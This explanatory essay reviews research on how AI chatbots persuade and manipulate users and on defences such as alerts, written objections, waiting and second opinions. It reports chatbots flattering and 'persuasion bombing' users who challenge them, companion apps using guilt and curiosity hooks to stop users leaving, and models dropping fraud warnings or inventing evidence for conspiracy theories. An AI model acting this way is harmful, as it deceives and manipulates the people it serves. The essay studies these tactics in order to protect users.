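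People may also have flagged little because someone the dog has just warned has little reason to click a flag. But that doesn't explain why they didn't report more manipulation afterwards, even though the dog had repeatedly pointed it out. Perhaps they barely read the messages, and the interruption alone was enough to make them look at the options again. A comparison group whose dog barked at random would have tested this, but the experiment didn't have one.

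Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise that a monitor is itself a kind of persuader if it changes people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and that a dishonest company could use one to steer its users. They want independent audits of such monitors. They also want the software to run on the user's own device, because it has to read every conversation, although their prototype did not yet do so.

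### The cost of false alarms

In the simple-alert group, the classifier caught about 8.7 of the 10 planned manipulations, but it also raised about four alerts on average over the other 18 replies. Two of the researchers judged a sample of conversations and found manipulation in only 2% of the replies where they had not planned any. Nearly all of those four alerts were therefore false alarms, which made up about a third of all alerts.

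A larger share of alerts would be wrong where manipulation is rarer. Suppose that 5 of every 100 replies are manipulative and the classifier performs as it did in the experiment. It would catch about four of the five but also flag about 21 of the other 95 replies, so more than four in five alerts would be wrong. Users who believed the false alerts would start to doubt good advice, and the rest would probably learn to ignore the alerts.

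Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less and less attention to a repeated warning, although changing its appearance slowed the decline. People also disregard warnings more when they interrupt another task. The Watchdog experiment lasted 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short to show how people respond after months of alerts.

Help during a conversation may also fail to teach people anything. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged information more accurately while an AI helped them, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. The AI was a chatbot that discussed the information with them, so an alert might have a different effect. But people who rely on software to notice manipulation get little practice noticing it themselves.

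### Making people stop and think

The alert that required a written answer used cognitive forcing, which makes people pause, answer a question or commit to a judgment before they can accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions. It also describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, though people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating.

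Much of the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from single decisions, where a person can settle on an answer before seeing the AI's. In a long conversation, the AI often raises the question itself, so the person has no earlier answer to compare. Manipulative replies are also mixed in with useful ones, and the person is repeatedly interrupted. People in the written-answer group had to write about 13 times in 28 replies. The software accepted any text, so they could type a word or two just to get back to the chat.

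Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing used up attention people needed to judge the reply, or led them to justify a choice they already favoured, but they tested neither explanation. Cognitive forcing doesn't always work for single decisions either. They cite a study of 373 people in which it failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The kind of question also matters. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel harder. People thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these worked less well. Asking both kinds may have been unhelpful or even harmful, so a longer checklist is not necessarily safer.

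### When a check brings new information

A pause may do more good if people learn something from it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try a health assistant that made false claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others were given a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was required for some and optional for others. The rest had no way to check.

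The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University's report on the study. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been more sceptical from the start, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that people are more likely to check information they already doubt, and that prompts do not make them more likely to check.

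The compulsory click seems to have helped and the compulsory writing did not, perhaps because the button gave people evidence about the claim, while the Watchdog's writing task left them with only their own thoughts. But the experiments differ in many other ways. Liao and Sundar's assistant also gave everyone false information, so their experiment can't show whether a check would restore trust in a true answer.

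### Checking without special software

Someone without a monitor to alert them can decide beforehand when to check. The easiest moment to remember is just before an action, such as paying, booking or signing. Checking before every purchase above a certain amount is manageable, but checking after every reply would soon become tiresome.

The check should use a source that the chatbot didn't write. In the Watchdog experiment, the Google listings showed that the recommended hotel cost more and had a lower rating. A traveller who compared the listings could have rejected that hotel without noticing that the chatbot had described it more warmly.

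One good question is probably enough, and "What does this recommendation take for granted?" has the best support. It might assume, for example, that the traveller cares more about charm than price. Because a persuasive AI can mislead with true facts, it's also worth looking up something the chatbot left out, such as what the alternative costs.

None of these experiments tested a rule that people have to remember and apply on their own, so a note kept with the bank card is a sensible precaution.

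## Should a user argue back?

Looking things up takes effort, and many people would rather just tell the chatbot it is wrong. Psychologists have long had good reasons to recommend arguing against a persuader, but most of their evidence comes from speeches and essays, where the persuader can't respond to objections.

### Why objections protect people

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1977 that a warning works by giving people time to rehearse counterarguments. In *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses* (1979), they warned some students, but not others, that a message was meant to persuade them. The warned students produced more counterarguments and fewer favourable thoughts, and the message persuaded them less. The warning made more difference when the subject affected the students directly. A warning may therefore prompt more thought when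 the message is about someone's own pension than when it is about a policy they have no stake in.

Wood and Quinn point out that people who want to seem flexible and open-minded may respond to a warning by softening their view instead of preparing objections.

Counterarguing is also only one way to resist. People can remind themselves why they hold their view, recall that others share it, avoid the message, or dismiss whoever sent it. Jacks and Cameron (2003) compared such strategies and found that people mostly preferred to defend their own view or counterargue, and seldom chose to attack the source. Valli and Nai (2022), who studied eight strategies, think researchers have neglected most strategies other than counterarguing and probably underestimated them. So counterarguing may have the most evidence partly because researchers have studied it most.

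### People argue less with a machine

If objections protect people, it matters whether they raise any with a chatbot. Tomaino and Jung had people discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their partner was another person and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both groups, with instructions to move people towards the opposite of their initial view, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed about their partner.

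People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's account for general readers gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said AI couldn't hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino and Jung propose that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a partner who seems impossible to persuade.

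Further experiments fit this explanation. People argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. Both changes reduced the supposed AI's advantage over the supposed human. That advantage disappeared when people received a one-way message, which they could not answer, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human.

In this research, the closest thing to advising people to argue back was giving them the goal of persuading the AI. This reduced the AI's advantage even though it could answer every objection, which is evidence in favour of arguing. But the AI always opposed what people already thought, on questions of taste and opinion. So although the experiments show that arguing helps people keep their views, they can't show whether those views were worth keeping.

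People who heard that a chatbot can change its mind argued more, but an adviser who tells users this is only partly right. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag et al., 2026) reports that language models change their stated position in response to persuasive prompts, and that the change grows over several turns. But a user who wins such an argument has probably changed only the replies in that conversation. The company's instructions stay the same, and the chatbot may recommend the same product again the next day.

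### Does an AI seem too neutral to argue with?

Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek offer another reason why people may become less wary. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes their four experiments, in which people read a message that opposed their own view of a policy, such as a case against vaccination for supporters of vaccines. Everyone on the same side of an issue read the same text, but the researchers told some readers that an AI wrote it and others that a person did.

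People were more open to the opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. They were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more of them, and they felt less hostile towards the other side. Tormala attributes this to people seeing AI as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them. He adds that the effect does not depend on whether the information is accurate.

The two explanations call for different advice. People who see a chatbot as a fixed machine need a reason to bother objecting, while those who see it as neutral need to be told that it may have a motive. The warnings that reduced political persuasion included this message.

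People can be open to a message without agreeing with it, though. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written policy messages that moved readers by 9.74 points on average. It found no significant difference in persuasion between readers who thought an AI had written the message and those who thought a human had. This agrees with Tomaino and Jung's result for one-way messages.

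Research on conversations has produced contradictory results. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed. One group then debated it for three rounds with a chatbot they knew was an AI. Another debated the same chatbot but thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A comparison group chatted about the fire department.

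Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. People found the AI less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom.

The two groups did not clearly differ in counterarguing. But Ballot and colleagues asked people whether they had looked for flaws and thought of disagreements, whereas Tomaino and Jung examined what people typed. People talking to a machine may have just as many objections but voice fewer of them.

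That still doesn't explain why the AI label made persuasion weaker in one study and stronger in the other. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become more cautious about chatbots, especially on health. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human, so the rest of that group may have been unusually trusting.

Other teams found that the label made no difference. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, and their chatbot worked equally well under either label. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* reports a similar result when people were told they were talking to a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson.

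In a debate experiment covered by the American magazine *Reason*, people agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. But they were guessing, and people who have just lost an argument may be quicker to suspect a machine. By contrast, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected an AI was involved.

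Telling users that they always argue back less against a machine would be wrong. The evidence linking arguing back to resisting persuasion looks stronger, since people also argued back more in the trials where a warning or disclosure reduced persuasion.

### When consultants challenged GPT-4

A chatbot may respond to an objection by trying harder to persuade the user. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues tracked 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the chatbot to clarify or justify its answers.

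When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added supporting statistics and other information. If they persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of effort and openness, but its conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

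*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 instead of 72. The larger figure may include people who did the task without trying to check the chatbot's answers.

The study usefully describes what users may run into, but it is weak evidence that arguing does harm. It used GPT-4, which is now an old model. The researchers also had to interpret the transcripts, and a reply full of statistics may simply be an answer to a consultant who asked for a justification. The consultants who pushed hardest may have been the ones who received the worst recommendations, so it is hard to say that pushing caused the stronger replies. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group that took its objections elsewhere, so it can't show whether debating GPT-4 made anyone more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

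Newer models may concede instead. A writer for Heterodox Academy, an American organisation that promotes open debate at universities, had a simulated user challenge the replies of several AI systems. The systems often praised the user's "insightful" comments. Such praise doesn't always mean that a model has conceded, since GPT-4 also told consultants they were right while defending its original conclusion. But combined with Bozdag and colleagues' results, it suggests that some chatbots will concede to users who are wrong.

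Users can't tell whether an objection was any good from whether the chatbot gives in or defends its answer. It may drop a correct answer because the user complained. It may also defend a wrong answer with ten more statistics, and the user may take the amount of material as a sign of a strong case.

Each objection also gives the chatbot another turn to add claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues linked more claims to greater persuasion. But extra turns may not always add much, since Argyle et al. (2025) found that interaction with an AI was hardly more persuasive than a single generic message.

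Strong opinions don't make people immune to persuasion by AI. In two experiments reported in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked with chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views, and those views became less extreme. Many people would welcome that result in politics, but a company could use the same kind of conversation to wear down a customer's well-founded refusal.

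### What arguing does to certainty

An argument can change how sure people are of an opinion without changing the opinion itself. In a chapter of a book on resistance edited by Knowles and Linn (2004), Tormala and Petty found that this change depends on how well people think they resisted. People become surer of their view if they believe they withstood a strong attack, and less sure if they believe they defended it poorly.

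Tormala and Petty did this work long before modern chatbots, but a chatbot could easily mislead people about how well they argued. Suppose a man thinks he can skip his blood pressure tablets on days when he feels well, and a chatbot correctly explains why he shouldn't. Following advice to argue back, he objects, and the chatbot calls his point insightful and softens its warning. He now thinks his belief has survived a challenge from a system with extensive medical knowledge, so his doctor may find him harder to convince.

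Arguing back could weaken a user's resistance if the chatbot has an answer to everything. Suppose a woman rightly thinks a savings product is too expensive. She objects to the charges, gets a fluent reply about long-term returns, and can't think of a response. She still refuses to buy it, but she is less sure of her reasons, so she may give in when the chatbot brings the product up again next week. An experiment that measured only her opinion that evening would have recorded that she resisted successfully.

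Both cases are examples of backfire because the man ends up surer of a mistake and the woman ends up doubting a sound judgment. The same changes in certainty would have been right if his belief had been true and the charges had been reasonable.

Users can't rely on their own confidence to tell whether they resisted, because people can apparently change their minds and feel surer than before. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people read or discussed arguments in Hebrew about controversial policies, from either an AI or a human. Their opinions changed significantly in every condition, and in most conditions they also became more confident.

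### Writing objections down first

Much of the conflict in this evidence disappears if an adviser separates thinking of objections from typing them into the chat. The people in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment resisted the message by thinking, and they received no reply. Tomaino explains that arguing protects people because it makes them produce reasons for their position, which they could do just as well on paper. The likely harms come when the chatbot responds by adding claims, flattering the user or producing an answer the user can't match. Someone who writes down objections without sending them should keep much of the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

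Suppose that a shop's chatbot offers a customer a five-year repair plan for a £400 washing machine, at £7 a month. Before she replies, she spends two minutes writing down why she might not want it. She then checks each objection using something that the chatbot didn't write. (The figures are invented.)

| Her objection | Where she checks it | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| It costs too much. | Her own arithmetic | Sixty payments of £7 come to £420, more than the price of the machine. |
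| I may already be covered. | The manufacturer's guarantee | It covers faults for two years, during which she would pay £168 for the plan. |
| It won't cover accidents. | The terms of the plan | It does cover them, so she crosses this objection out. |

If she had typed her first objection into the chat, the chatbot could have replied that the plan costs only 23p a day, that a single repair can cost £150, and that accidents are included. All of this might be true and the total would still be £420, but she would have had three new claims to think about before looking into her other two objections.

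She might still buy the plan, for instance because a sudden repair bill would be hard to pay. Crossing out the mistaken objection and confirming the others are both meant to help her make a better decision, whether or not she buys it. People who list only reasons against a suggestion can talk themselves out of good advice.

Opinions, political or otherwise, need a slightly different list. The user could add the reasons for their present view, since McGuire's students needed such reasons when an attack used unfamiliar arguments. They could also write down one finding that would change their mind, which would give them something to look up besides evidence for what they already believe.

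Users can still question a chatbot, since it may have a good answer and asking is often the quickest way to find out. A narrow question with an answer they can check, such as which clause of the plan covers accidents, gives the chatbot less opportunity to persuade them than asking why they should buy the plan. Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic replies instead of confident narratives. Their study did not compare people who followed this advice with people who didn't.

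The advice to write objections down first is also an inference. None of the experiments described here assigned some people to list objections privately and others to debate the chatbot, and then compared how well they judged its claims.

The writing tasks in the MindFort and Watchdog experiments are a discouraging precedent, since neither clearly helped people resist. Writing one short list beforehand and then looking things up takes less effort than answering repeated alerts and gives people more information, but many may still skip it when the chatbot has already given them a convincing answer.

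## Does it help to leave, wait or ask someone else?

People need some doubt to write down objections and check them, and those who already trust the persuader may have none. Banks and police face this problem when a customer insists that a fraudster is genuine. Much of what they have tried, such as delaying a payment or bringing in another person, happens outside the conversation, so nobody has to out-argue the fraudster.

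### Why fraud victims dismiss warnings

*Mental States* interviewed 17 Chinese adults aged 18 to 25 who had lost money to online fraud. Nine saw a warning from the payment service as they paid. Six people skipped it, and five wondered why it had appeared. Of those five, four came up with an innocent explanation on their own and two asked the fraudster about it.

Some frauds began by exciting victims with an easy, well-paid task. Later, after putting in their own money and losing part of it, victims became anxious and wanted it back. They were influenced by sunk costs, meaning money already spent that may never be recovered. Some said that after losing a large sum they had to believe the fraudster, even though they sometimes suspected him of lying. Accepting the warning would have meant accepting that the money was gone.

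Fraudsters can also prepare victims for questions. A fraudster might tell a man to keep an investment secret from his family and to say, if the bank asks, that the money is for a new kitchen. His family can't object to an investment they don't know about, and the bank clerk hears a calm, ordinary explanation. But the instruction to lie is a warning sign, because an honest adviser has no reason to ask a customer to deceive a bank.

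The researchers used the interviews to write two new warnings and tested them for two months on the Chinese payment service Alipay. The existing warning had the heading "Beware of Fraud" and listed common scams. One new warning said that the current transaction was highly likely to be deceptive. The other told people that someone might be scamming them, described a specific trick and suggested verifying the order on an official platform before paying.

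| Warning | Fraud cases per 10,000 warnings | Safe payments that went ahead per 10,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 24 | 9,458 |
| "Highly likely to be deceptive" | 13 | 9,036 |
| Specific trick and what to do instead | 17 | 9,086 |

(The researchers print the fraud rates without a unit, but their test statistics fit only if the rates are percentages.)

A more direct warning helped some people who were about to pay a fraudster. For each fraud it prevented, about 38 people with a safe payment stopped or hesitated. That seems a reasonable trade-off when hesitating takes a few minutes. The new warnings differed from the old one in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the test which change mattered.

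### Letters to people who are sending money

A letter that refers to a person's own payments is harder to dismiss than a general warning. Since March 2013, police and the consumer protection agency in Western Australia have sent such letters under Project Sunbird. They look at money sent from the state to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. According to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*, analysts first remove business payments and money that African residents send to relatives. Most of the remaining senders are in a relationship with someone they met online and have never seen in person.

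People who keep paying after the first letter get a second one with more detail about the likely fraud, as The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim* explains. The agencies sent 1,969 first letters between March 2013 and July 2014. About 66% of recipients stopped sending money, and another 14% sent less. Of those who received a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% cut back. WA ScamNet's *Scam Review 15* puts the share who stopped at 64% in 2013–14 and 72% the following year.

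These figures probably overstate what the letters achieved, because nobody compared the recipients with similar people who got no letter. Some recipients would have stopped sending money anyway when they ran out of it or became suspicious. A researcher writing for the QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre adds that the evaluation covers only three months and those five countries. Fraudsters have also begun asking victims to pay into Australian accounts whose owners pass the money on, and a victim who switched to one would count as a success.

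Some recipients needed more than a letter. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* describes detectives preparing to visit 20 people in one town who had sent a total of $76,684 to Africa. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird* reports that convincing victims often takes a lot of time. If relatives fail to persuade someone in one evening, that doesn't mean nothing will work.

### Stopping a payment against someone's wishes

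A letter leaves people free to carry on paying, but a bank can intervene more firmly. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that someone is defrauding a customer can call the police. A bank may also delay a payment or ring a trusted contact whom the customer has named in advance. A well-coached victim could get around all three measures by reassuring the police officer, waiting out the delay and telling the contact that everything is fine. A delay is most useful if somebody uses it to show the victim new evidence.

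Singapore has gone further with its Protection from Scams Act 2025, which lets the police order banks to block a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The law is for victims who, in the words of The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024), "insist they are not being scammed". According to the law firm Rajah & Tann, before giving such an order an officer must reasonably believe that the person is about to give money to a scammer, or to borrow for a scammer's benefit, and that the order is necessary to protect them.

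An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The person can still withdraw money for daily living expenses. In The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, a minister defends the law by citing the case of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

The police have used this power sparingly. By 15 February 2026, seven and a half months after the law took effect, they had issued 12 orders and lifted one, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Text alerts are much more common. The Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025* reports more than 32,800 alerts to over 26,000 victims in a year.

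Losses to scams in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, but a dozen orders can't explain much of the drop. In its *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, the police force credits a range of measures, including directives requiring Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams. Nobody has published a comparison showing what happens to people under an order, or whether they still believe the scammer when the order ends.

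Adults may normally give their savings to anyone they like, so these orders need a good justification. The best one is that the woman in the minister's example wanted to help a lover who did not exist, and did not want to give S$400,000 to a criminal. Blocking the transfer would therefore have served her actual purpose, even though it overruled her decision.

That argument works only if the police are right. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* explains that an order stays in force during an appeal and that the Commissioner of Police makes the final decision, so the police review their own judgment. Abdul Aziz (2025) reports for the news agency Bernama that officers may also consider information from relatives. Relatives may know the person best, but some hope to inherit the money.

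Even a correct order burdens victims, because they have to apply for each withdrawal. One member of parliament asked about milder restrictions, such as transaction limits, that would avoid this. Such restrictions seem better wherever they would prevent most of the loss.

The objection is weaker when a victim puts other people's money at risk. WA ScamNet describes a man who sent at least $200,000 of other people's money to criminals overseas. He promised a court that he would stop taking money from others, then broke the promise.

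A similar power over people whom a chatbot has persuaded would be hard to defend, because police can investigate whether a lover exists but should not decide whether someone has been persuaded of the wrong immigration policy. For financial decisions, people can instead set their own limits while they are calm, by lowering their daily transfer limit or naming a trusted contact. They are less likely to resent a limit they chose than one a relative imposes.

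### Leaving a chatbot that asks people to stay

Users can leave a chatbot by closing the window, but some say goodbye first, and several companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, take advantage of this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

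The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of short conversations, said goodbye 200 times on each app and classified the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure, curiosity or a similar tactic to prolong the conversation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app doesn't have to work this way.

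De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants knew they could leave after its reply or keep chatting. The table shows how long they stayed on average and how many more messages they wrote.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.60 |
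| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| It complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| It needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.93 |

The hint that there was something more to say led people to write about 16 times as many messages as the friendly goodbye did. (The researchers' own summary gives "up to 14×".) The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote more after a friendly goodbye. The hint kept people for less than a minute and a half longer, although that is enough time for a chatbot to make another offer.

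Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. People who received the hint were curious about what the chatbot would say. Anger was linked to more messages and more words after all five manipulative replies, but not to more time, which suggests that people sent quick, short retorts. One told the chatbot, "You can't stop me." Anger may therefore be a poor defence, because an angry user may keep the conversation going by objecting to it. But the researchers measured anger after people had left, so the extra exchange may have caused some of it.

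Many people also stayed polite. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which users wrote back after a manipulative reply. Users repeated that they were leaving in 75.4% of them and answered courteously in 42.8%, even when the chatbot had pretended to restrain them. People can walk away from a machine without embarrassment, but this freedom is less useful than it sounds because some don't use it.

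In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In another, people only read the replies. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app. The hint did not, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, so a company that wants to keep its customers has good reason to choose it.

The simplest precaution users can take is to close the app without saying goodbye, or to say goodbye and not answer any reply. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test this advice, and their participants had talked with the chatbot for only a few minutes. Someone who has confided in one for a year may find either option much harder.

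### What a wait can and can't undo

Leaving stops a chatbot from making more claims, but the user has already heard some. How much those claims still influence the user a few weeks later depends on what the AI argued.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports a similar result for conversations about election candidates. In the later contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people for their opinions again after five to ten months.

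Corrections of conspiracy theories have lasted better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory each participant believed. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

| What the AI argued | Effect at first (points out of 100) | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| For a British policy (2025) | Not given for this group | 36% to 42% of it after a month |
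| For an election candidate | 2 to 3 | About a third of it after a month |
| For a British policy (2026) | 12.9 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Against a conspiracy theory | 16.8 | No detectable fading after 2 months |

The difference between the last row and the others is hard to explain. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that conversations about conspiracy theories became much less effective only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. People may remember a fact that settles a question for them. But the political conversations were also full of facts, and much of their effect still faded. Perhaps people hear the other side of a political question again within days, while few hear a new defence of their conspiracy theory.

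Evidence that a correction changes how people judge later events is weaker. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), an AI challenged people's conspiracy theories in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in a comparison group. Two months after discussing the first attempt on Trump with the AI, people were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about an attack on a church a few weeks later.

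All the lasting changes came from an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory. Nobody knows how long a false belief planted by an AI would last, because researchers who run such experiments correct the belief straight away.

Waiting is therefore better at preventing a rash act than at restoring an earlier opinion. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman on Monday evening to move her savings into a new fund. If she waits until Friday, she will no longer be tired or excited, she will feel less pressure from any deadline, and she will have had time to compare the charges. But she will probably still remember the chatbot's reasons and find them convincing. If she hasn't looked anything up by then, she may buy the fund on Friday anyway.

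A longer wait might help more. About four and a half months after talking to an AI about giving to Save the Children, people were no more generous than others when they made a new decision. But few financial decisions can wait that long, and these people had already made their first donation.

The follow-ups also measured the effect of a single conversation, but a persistent persuader would try again. Suppose a chatbot moves someone 10 points in each monthly conversation, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. The change would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off just below 17. These figures are invented, and repeated arguments may well have less effect, but they illustrate why waiting a month does little for someone who keeps talking to the same chatbot.

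### Asking a person or another AI

Waiting helps more if someone else looks at the decision. Many people would now ask another chatbot, but a sycophantic one might encourage an investor who is already enthusiastic.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested this with seven AI models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. He wrote 12 investment offers, six of which no sensible adviser could recommend. Some of these six promised impossible returns, such as 40% a year with no risk. Others copied well-known frauds or reported results too steady to believe. The other six offers were three safe funds and three risky but lawful investments.

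The scripted investor asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already keen in the other half. If the AI warned him, he pushed back twice, for example by saying he had done his research or that other people were investing. Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to play the adviser in the same situations.

| First response | AI models | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|
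| Recommended a fraudulent offer | 0% | 13% to 14% |
| Recommended a risky but lawful one | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Recommended a safe fund | 44.1% | 78.3% |

The investor's enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings. After he pushed back, 16% to 26% of the human advisers who had warned him said they had stopped warning him, while at most 8% of the AI responses dropped the warning. The real gap may be smaller, because the human figures were lower when an AI judged what the advisers had written than when the advisers reported it themselves.

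Some models warned more firmly than others. Claude and Gemini gave slightly stronger warnings after the investor objected, but GPT-4o mini's weakened by 2.3 points on a five-point scale. In one conversation, it dropped its warning and gave him a checklist for going ahead. Gemini was weaker than the others on frauds that looked credible. In an additional test, instructions to keep the user satisfied made the warnings milder but did not eliminate them.

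The AI advisers were selective in their warnings and gave almost none about the safe funds. But they recommended fewer than half of those funds, so an investor who wanted encouragement to start saving might have done better with a person.

Powdthavee's frauds were clearer than many real ones, and his human advisers were members of the public, not professionals. More importantly, no real investor received the advice. The experiment shows that an AI will usually warn someone about a blatant fraud, but not that a person who has already sent money will listen. The victims who asked a fraudster to explain a warning had received an accurate one.

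A relative can do things that a chatbot usually can't, such as sitting with someone while they ring the bank or noticing that they have become secretive. Relatives are less useful for judging an unfamiliar investment, and arguing about it may make the person defend it. A good compromise is for the relative to suggest an adviser who has no stake in the decision and let the person choose what to ask.

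### When a second AI is independent

Another AI is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's reason for persuading the user. If an app offered a "second opinion" from a model with a different name but gave both models the same instruction to sell, changing the model would make little difference.

Conversely, a second opinion from the same model can help if its instructions differ. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points. Participants then learned that the AI had misled them, and the same model corrected its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In a later experiment with newer models, such a follow-up also reversed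 the false beliefs but preserved the changes that came from accurate conversations, as selective resistance requires.

These corrections had an advantage over an ordinary second opinion, because the researchers knew the first AI had misled people and told them so. A user who asks another chatbot doesn't know which of the two to believe.

Asking a model from another company also gives users some protection if the first one is misleading. When the team told four leading models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence, three promoted it in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% and usually argued against the theory instead. But users can't tell which model would refuse, and a new release may behave differently.

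Asking the second AI to check each fact is not enough. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, partly by selecting true but misleading facts. A second AI that receives only the first one's list could confirm every item and miss what the first one left out.

It's therefore better to start a new conversation with a different company's assistant and describe the decision without including the first chatbot's argument or saying which option looks best. The saver might write, "I have £20,000 that I won't need for ten years. What should I compare before choosing a fund?" If the answer mentions something important that the first chatbot left out, such as charges, she can look it up in the fund's own documents. This procedure is an inference from the experiments, and nobody has tested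 it against asking the second AI whether the first one was right.

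## How can advice be tested against a persistent AI?

Much of the advice about chatbots, such as writing objections down first, is untested. Existing trials tested advice under favourable conditions. People usually had one conversation, minutes after reading the advice, with a chatbot that didn't know what they had read. A company whose customers had all read the same warning could prepare its chatbot to answer it.

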